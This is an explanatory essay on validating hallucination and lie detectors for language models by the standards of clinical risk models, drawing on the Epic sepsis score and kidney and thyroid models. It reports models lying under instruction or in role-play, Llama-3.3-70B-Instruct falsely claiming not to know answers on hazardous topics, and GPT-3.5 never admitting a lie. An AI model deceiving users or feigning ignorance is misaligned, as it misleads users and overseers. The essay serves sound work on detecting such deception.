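# External validation of hallucination and deception detectors by the standards of clinical prediction models

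## What the detectors do and how clinical risk models are tested

Language models sometimes make false statements or contradict what they otherwise give as true. A detector is any method that scores a model's output for falsehood or deception, where a high score marks a likely falsehood or lie. Companies want to use detectors to decide which answers a person should check. Safety researchers want to use them to audit models and to work out afterwards what a model did. A paper that introduces a detector usually reports one performance score on one benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or conversations with known labels.

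Doctors have used scores of this kind for longer. Their risk models turn a patient's characteristics into a probability of disease or death, and many looked accurate on the patients their developers had studied but did worse on other patients. Medical statisticians responded by testing models on new populations, checking over the years that predicted risks still match observed ones, and writing checklists of what a study must report. The question is which of these standards should apply to claims about detectors, and which published detector results would meet them.

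### Five kinds of detector

Detectors differ in the access they need to the monitored model, the language model whose outputs they score. White-box detectors read its internal activations or token probabilities, while black-box detectors use only text.

Activation probes are white-box. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on those numbers. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest roles, averaged the activations over the responses in each role, and subtracted the mean of the honest roles from the mean of the deceptive ones. The difference is a direction d in the space of activations. A new response with average activations z gets the score z · d/‖d‖, which is higher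 the further z is along the deceptive direction. Scoring a response takes one dot product, so a probe adds almost no computation, and it might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Many other probes get their direction from logistic regression on labelled honest and dishonest answers.

Token-probability classifiers use the probabilities a model assigns to every token it might write next. Low or scattered probabilities suggest that the model is guessing. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024) describes a simple version in which a logistic regression or a small neural network takes four numerical features of the probabilities and learns from labelled examples to separate hallucinated text from sound text. The probabilities there come from a second language model that processes the same text. Researchers disagree about what to call this family. Dubanowska,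 Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) class it as grey-box in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), who work at the bank BNY, call it black-box in *From Tokens to Semantics* because commercial interfaces sometimes expose the probabilities, though when they requested the five most likely candidates for each token, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned only one. The family counts as white-box if that term covers any method that uses more than the text.

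A third approach asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known version, semantic entropy, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They group the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one when only the random seed changes. A version of the method is black-box because it needs only the text of the answers.

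The fourth approach is to ask follow-up questions, on the idea that a model that has just lied answers unrelated questions differently. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote 48 fixed yes/no questions to ask a model after a suspected lie, each in a fresh copy of the conversation. Some concern lying, some are factual, and some make no sense ("Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). The 48 answers go into a logistic regression fitted on lies and truths from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked directly whether it had just told one.

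Finally, a second language model can read the transcript and give a verdict. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-5.5 Pro as such a judge in *Did you lie?* The judge was given the whole conversation, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), but not the system prompt, which would have contained any instruction to lie. It rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as an alarm, a cut-off they chose by judgement rather than by tuning on data. Detectors can also combine families. For example, one probe in the same study reads the activations as the model answers yes or no to a question about whether it lied.

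### Hallucinations and lies

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, whether or not the model represents it as false. A lie contradicts what the model believes, as far as anyone can establish that belief. Pacchiardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under ordinary prompting. Al Zami and colleagues take a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. For simple factual questions, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) expresses the hallucination rate as 1 − P(truth) and the lying rate as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), which is the share of false answers when the model has an instruction or incentive to give them.

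A detector can be good at one of these and useless at the other. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, and they explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data and lies told in pursuit of a reward. If a model tells the same lie ten times out of ten, its entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model told the truth every time. The method also misses honest errors that a model repeats consistently. Among questions that produced hallucinations, Pawar and colleagues found that the share with all sampled answers in a single group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

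The opposite failure is as easy to produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues manually replaced the correct answers of models that were answering truthfully with false ones, then asked the follow-up questions. The detector still gave a low probability of lying. That result is correct for a lie detector, because the model had not lied, but anyone using the tool to catch factual errors would have missed them.

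Sometimes no reader, human or machine, can tell from a reply alone whether it is a lie. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues use, models are asked about hazardous topics and whether they know the answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied "I do not know the answer." 190 times in those exact words. In 78 cases the reply was a lie, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and in the other 112 it was honest.

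Whether a false statement made in role-play counts as a lie depends on the definition chosen. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play roles such as a staunch conspiracy theorist, and collected answers such as that the Moon landing was filmed on a set. They count these answers as lies because they contradict what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, and because they still misinform a user who reads them. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious, because a model in a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, and then by their definition it has not lied. Two careful teams could therefore label the same transcript differently, which would change a detector's accuracy.

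### Counting hits and false alarms

In an invented example, a detector scores 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain a lie, and raises an alarm whenever a transcript's score passes a chosen threshold.

| | Lie | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that set off an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that set off an alarm, 90 of 900, or 10%, so the true negative rate is 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, or 85%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%.

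The positive predictive value affects a reviewer most directly, since more than half of the alarms they check are false. It also depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that contain a lie. If 10 of the 1,000 transcripts contained a lie instead of 100, the same detector would raise about 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The positive predictive value would drop to about 7%, while balanced accuracy would still be 85%.

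These numbers are all calculated at a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies. Medical papers often call the same quantity the c statistic.

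AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing in practice. Al Zami and colleagues found that one probe ranked lies above honest answers well on the hazardous-topics data but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's standard threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They then set a separate threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its own honest answers. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught half of the lies on any model.

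### Clinical prediction models, at home and away

A clinical prediction model combines several facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms, to estimate the risk that a disease is present now or that an event will happen later. The PREDICT model, for example, estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and add that very few models reach routine use. One reason they give is that developers often fail to evaluate a model fairly on the people it is for.

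Testing a model on the same data used to fit it can be misleading. Collins and colleagues show this with data from a trial of trauma patients. They fitted a model of death within 28 days with 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. On the full data, its AUROC was 0.815. When they fitted it to small samples and tested it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

Internal validation corrects for this optimism using the original data source. There are three common ways of doing it:

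- In a split sample, developers build the model on one random part of the data and test it on the rest.
- In k-fold cross-validation they cut the data into, say, five parts, build on four, test on the fifth, rotate until every part has served as the test, and average the results.
- In bootstrapping they draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and rebuild the model on it. The new model's score on its own sample, minus its score on the original data, estimates the optimism. They repeat this some 500 times and subtract the average gap from the original score.

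Collins and colleagues advise against the split sample in most cases, although it is routine in machine learning. With little data, it leaves too few cases to build the model and too few to test it, and with a great deal of data it adds nothing. Researchers may also be tempted to repeat the split until they like the result. The test cases still come from the same place and period as the rest, and *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* notes that a random split creates differences in time or place only by chance.

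External validation tests a finished model on data collected separately from the data used to develop it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that this means applying the model as originally specified, with no refitting. Temporal validation uses later patients, usually from the same hospital, while geographic validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries. If the new patients closely resemble the old ones, the study tests whether the result can be reproduced. If researchers deliberately choose patients who differ, the study tests transportability, which is how well the model's performance holds up in a different but related population.

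A clinical model's performance often drops considerably on new patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in other data. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, treats a drop as informative and not necessarily a failure, provided someone finds out why it happened.

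Sometimes performance drops because the model learned the wrong thing. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight and history, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, about chance. A random split could not have exposed this, because the training and test images came from the same scanners.

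Detectors can also rely on something that usually accompanies truth instead of on truth itself. von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which the two conflict. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. One answer gives the correct sum in the wrong brackets, and the other gives a wrong sum in square brackets. A probe that scores the wrong sum as more likely to be true has learned to detect whether the answer follows instructions. All eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the tests.

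Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients, measurements and medical practice keep changing. A good external result shows only that the model worked in one place at one time. Like Collins and colleagues, they also object to journals requiring an external validation in every paper that introduces a model, because researchers may then pick whatever convenient dataset makes the model look good.

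### Ranking well and being right about the risk

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not, and AUROC measures it. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about ten of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk, for example, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that had almost the same AUROC in two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with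 110 for QRISK2. Statisticians usually summarise calibration errors with two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope.

Many detector scores are not probabilities. A projection onto a direction, an entropy or a grade out of ten cannot be compared with observed frequencies until someone converts it to a probability. In practice, these detectors depend on a suitable threshold much as clinical models depend on calibration. Pacchiardi and colleagues used a logistic regression, which does output a probability, but they still had trouble with the threshold. One threshold would have worked for many of their experiments, but some needed a different one, and finding it requires labelled data from the new setting.

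### From patients to transcripts

The clinical vocabulary carries over to detectors as follows.

| In the clinic | For a detector |
|---|---|
| Patient | Transcript, or a single answer |
| Predictors, such as age and blood pressure | Activations, token probabilities, repeated answers, replies to follow-up questions, or the text itself |
| Hospital | Task, or monitored model |
| Later years | Later versions or uses of the monitored model |
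| Outcome | Lie or false statement |
| Reference standard | Labelling procedure |

On this reading, testing on a random hold-out from one benchmark is internal validation, however large the benchmark, and so is the five-fold cross-validation that Pawar and colleagues used. A new task or a new monitored model corresponds to a new hospital and can matter as much. One of their scores, a variant of semantic entropy that needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.468 on the financial summaries when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers and 0.750 when GPT-5.4 did.

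Pacchiardi and colleagues came close to the clinical form of external validation in 2023. They fitted their detector on GPT-3.5, froze its weights, and tested it on new question topics, other kinds of lies and other models. Its AUROC stayed above 0.99 on the new topics but fell to 0.76 on role-play scenarios where a lie would serve the model's goal, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. On answers that flattered a user's mistaken opinion it was 0.42, worse than chance, though a version of the detector that used the probabilities of yes and no reached 0.74. Across five fine-tuned copies of one small model, LLaMA-7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 1.00.

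The analogy with clinical risk models needs care for probes because activations differ from one model to the next. Researchers therefore commonly refit a probe for each model, as Cooney and colleagues did with every trainable detector in their study. A good result after refitting supports the training method, but does not show that an already trained detector would work on a different model without refitting.

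The two fields differ most in how much they can take for granted about the reference standard, the last row of the table. A reference standard is the procedure that decides which cases are truly positive. Riley and colleagues list questions to ask about it, including whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. Medicine's standards are imperfect. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on 52. For hallucinations, the standard is often an automatic comparison of the model's answer with a stored one, or a language model's judgement of whether the two agree. For lies, the standard must also establish what the monitored model believed, which no laboratory test does.

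## The Epic sepsis score: a deployed risk model tested by outsiders

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score meant to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps its coefficients small to limit overfitting. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculated a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

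Epic built the score on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's own documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021 the score had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The researchers who tested it that year believed they were the first outsiders to do so.

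### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined the scores of 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. None of the data used to develop the model came from Michigan. The team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%) by this definition.

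The score's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. The positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every repeat alert. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught. Only 183 of those patients, or 7% of all patients with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

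In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure. Epic's developers had counted patients as septic when the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and between departments. They had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. The difference between the two AUROCs therefore reflects these definitions as well as how poorly the score transferred to a new setting.

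### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the score. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. The company added that its customers could see the full formula, and it counted the 183 patients as a success because staff might otherwise have missed them.

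The complaint about the threshold is partly right about false alarms. But Michigan had chosen 6 for its own wards, within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold could not have caught more than the 33% of cases caught at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model. Whether helping them justifies nearly 6,800 other alerts depends on how harmful missed cases and false alarms are, which medical statisticians weigh against each other with a measure called net benefit.

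There is also some evidence that hospitals using the score treated patients better. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director said that the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland had given antibiotics almost an hour sooner. Another hospital system found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it switched on the alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) are wary of that result because the study compared patients before and after the change and found its cases through billing codes. Staff who are thinking about sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment did not improve.

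### Alerts that came after the doctors

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues at Michigan then asked how much of the score's accuracy came from information that doctors already had. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), they calculated its performance on 77,582 hospital stays at three successively earlier cut-offs, using the patient's highest score before each one.

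| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so a positive predictive value of 5% means that an alert before staff had acted carried almost no information.

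This problem is called label leakage, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. The score used antibiotics as a predictor, and in 85% of stays with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. But an earlier cut-off also leaves a model with less data, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the score also did poorly in practice in two Texas departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

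A lie detector could have the same flaw. If researchers test it on whole conversations, including turns after a user has challenged the lie, a high score may only reflect what the user noticed.

### Case mix, outcome definition and measurement

When a model moves to a new hospital, several things that affect its transportability usually change together. The later sepsis studies make it possible to look at each one separately.

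The effect of the outcome definition is the easiest to isolate. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's score on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Clinicians never saw the scores. The researchers compared the same scores for the same patients with three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the international consensus definition, on which the hospitals had trained the model) and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition, so the choice of definition alone changed the AUROC by as much as 0.09. The Medicare definition gave the highest AUROC, but its positive predictive value was 7%, compared with 11% under Sepsis-3, at thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. This is partly because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3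 definition.

AUROC also depends on case mix, the range of patients a hospital sees. In the same study, using the same Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The higher figure is due in large part to people who were never very ill. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 patients had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below someone in intensive care. A benchmark full of plainly true answers would inflate a hallucination detector's AUROC in the same way.

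Case mix also helps to explain differences between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the original score in nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The score performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because very sick patients look septic whether or not they are. A high base rate doesn't always make ranking harder, though, because ranking depends on how different the cases look from the non-cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of ovarian cancer models in 17 centres, where 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' AUROCs were higher at the specialist centres (0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93).

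The third source of variation is measurement, since two hospitals may record the same predictor in different ways or at different times. In another study of ovarian tumours cited by Van Calster and colleagues, about 20% of the variation in whether a patient's record showed hormonal therapy came from differences between the clinicians who took the histories. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement can make a model's predictions worse if developers fitted the model to rough measurements.

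The revised Epic score is unreliable in the first hour of a visit unless the result of a complete blood count is available, and Epic advises hospitals to discard first-hour scores calculated without one. How often this matters depends partly on how quickly a hospital can draw and process blood. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, before the model could give a usable warning, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

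### The revised score at four health systems

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had begun revising the model in February 2021 and had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust the model with data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

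| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. The original ran in the background at the same four systems, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also depends much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they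 used the first lactate order as the cut-off.

Even after local adjustment, the hospitals needed different thresholds. A threshold of about 35 catches 60% of cases in Cleveland, but the equivalent threshold in Michigan is 14, so using 35 there would catch fewer. Most alerts were also still false. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

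### Why one good validation is not enough

Because of this kind of variation, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated. They see no scientific basis for declaring a model valid once its AUROC passes 0.7 or 0.8. They recommend testing a model in many places, reporting how much the results vary, and testing it again locally before use.

Their clearest example is a model that predicts death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result for a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied much more. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. In one hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, and in another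 only about half as many.

*Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) helps check whether these examples are unusually bad by analysing 469 cardiovascular models with 1,603 external validations in total. It assumes that a model's true AUROC varies between settings, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Each study measures that true value with its own sampling error.

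Further validations reduce the uncertainty about μ, but they don't reduce τ, because the settings really do differ. However many studies researchers carry out, the 95% prediction interval for the next setting cannot become narrower than

μ ± 1.96τ.

Across the 469 models, the estimated mean of τ was 0.055, which gives a margin of about 0.11 on either side. A model with an average AUROC of 0.75 could plausibly have an AUROC anywhere from 0.64 to 0.86 in the next hospital.

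A model's first validation can be misleading. CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina, had an AUROC of 0.82 in its first validation (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the pooled estimate was 0.69, and its confidence interval (0.63 to 0.76) was entirely below the first one. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good. Yet 51% of the models in the analysis had only one external validation.

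The value of 0.055 applies to cardiovascular models, and there is no reason to expect the same value for detectors. Detectors may well vary more, since the results of Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector differed widely between fine-tuned copies of one small language model.

### Targeted validation and the objection that every claim is local

If performance varies this much, a statement such as "the Epic score has an AUROC of 0.90" is incomplete unless it specifies the population and use. This is the reason for targeted validation, which means testing a model on the people it is meant for, in the setting where staff will use it. Riley and colleagues add that the test must use only inputs available at the moment of use. If surgeons want a risk estimate before an operation, for example, the test must not use measurements taken during it. By that standard, the 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues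 obtained from all scores up to discharge does not measure how well the score warns of sepsis early.

Even within one hospital system, the relevant measure of performance depends on how the score is used. At Emory, the revised score had an AUROC of 0.90 when Wong and colleagues evaluated each patient's stay as a whole. When they evaluated each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 4%. The first result is relevant to a hospital that wants a watchlist of patients, and the second to one that wants a nurse to respond to each alarm.

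One objection is that this makes every claim about a model local, so nobody could say anything useful about it before trying it. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) accept that conclusion and want to replace external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own past data, run it for a while without using its output in patient care, adjust it, and keep checking it after launch. Many clinical models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order and when. Youssef and colleagues argue that if such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one should ask how that was possible.

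They are right that a hospital should test a model before relying on it, and Epic's move to local adjustment supports them. But results from elsewhere are still useful. Riley and colleagues point out that good performance in many different settings makes good performance in an untested one more likely, and van Leeuwen and colleagues show how to calculate a range for the performance to expect there. A buyer can use that range to judge whether a model is worth testing locally. Local trials also need enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 in the smaller outcome group, which a small hospital may take a long time to collect.

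Testing a score on local data can still mislead if the test is badly designed. The AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 all came from the same hospital's own patients. A hospital that counted every prediction up to discharge would have concluded that the score worked very well.

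## Kidney injury models in US veterans' hospitals: how calibration drifts

A risk model can also go wrong in the hospitals where its developers built it. Patients and treatments change over the years while the model's formula stays the same, so the predicted risks gradually stop matching how often the outcome occurs, a problem called calibration drift. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, tracked it for nine years in the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

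Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. The team built seven models to predict a patient's risk of developing it in hospital, using admissions from 2003. Their methods included logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. The team then tested each model on admissions from every year up to 2012.

All seven models ranked patients about as well at the end of the period as at the beginning, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were getting older and more had a history of diabetes or cancer. A general fall like this makes every predicted risk too high but leaves the patients in much the same order.

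Overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury. The methods diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed, for example if a drug that once signalled high risk no longer did. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found a similar pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission, where the random forest, the neural network and one penalised regression were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. One plausible reason is that a flexible model fits the risk well for more kinds of patient, so it matters less when some kinds become more common.

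But tree-based models are not always the safer choice. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of forecasting methods, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later patients, while the tree-based models gave risks that were somewhat too extreme.

The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much more than that of the kidney injury models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, while better care lowered the death rate. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with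 no downward trend, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The intercept, the slope and four levels of calibration

Statisticians measure these errors on the scale of log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds. To check a model on new patients, they fit the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk).

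Perfect predictions give a = 0 and b = 1. The number b is the calibration slope, and it measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. Without the logarithms, the equation reads

observed odds = eᵃ × (predicted odds)ᵇ.

Suppose a = 0 and b = 0.5. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% has predicted odds of 9. The observed odds are the square root of 9, or 3, so the real risk is 75%. Similarly, a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of 25%. A slope below 1 therefore means the predictions are too extreme in both directions, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

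Calibration-in-the-large describes only whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Statisticians measure it by fixing b at 1 and estimating a, which is then called the calibration intercept. A negative value means the model overestimates risk. In the veterans' hospitals, the fall in kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2% reduced the odds from 0.083 to 0.066. If nothing else had changed, a model that was perfectly calibrated at the start would have ended with an intercept of ln(0.066/0.083), or about −0.23.

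In *Calibration*, Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- Moderate calibration requires predicted and observed risks to agree at every level of risk. A model can pass the weak test and fail this one if the true relation is a curve and not a straight line.
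- Strong calibration requires agreement for every possible combination of patient characteristics. They call this utopian.

Checking for moderate calibration takes a lot of data. One suggested minimum is 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. For smaller samples, Van Calster and colleagues think it reasonable to report only the calibration intercept and slope. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review of machine-learning models for kidney injury, which found that developers seldom reported any measure of calibration.

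### A thyroid cancer model with an AUROC of 0.89 and a slope of 0.30

A recent thyroid cancer study shows how differently a model can perform on ranking and calibration. Some thyroid cancers do not respond, or stop responding, to radioactive iodine, the usual treatment after surgery. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a random forest to predict which patients would have such cancers, using only facts known before the first dose. They fitted it on patients from a hospital in Nanjing, held back 90 others from there for an internal test, and then tested the finished model on 122 patients from a second hospital.

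| | Internal test | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Patients whose cancer resisted treatment | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |

A slope of 0.304 means that patients' risks differ much less than the model predicts. If the model gives one patient a risk of 10% and another a risk of 50%, the second patient's predicted odds are nine times the first's. The actual odds ratio is about two (9 to the power 0.304). Among the 43 patients at the second hospital whom the model placed in its high-risk group, the average predicted risk was 68%, but only 16 (37%) had a cancer that resisted treatment.

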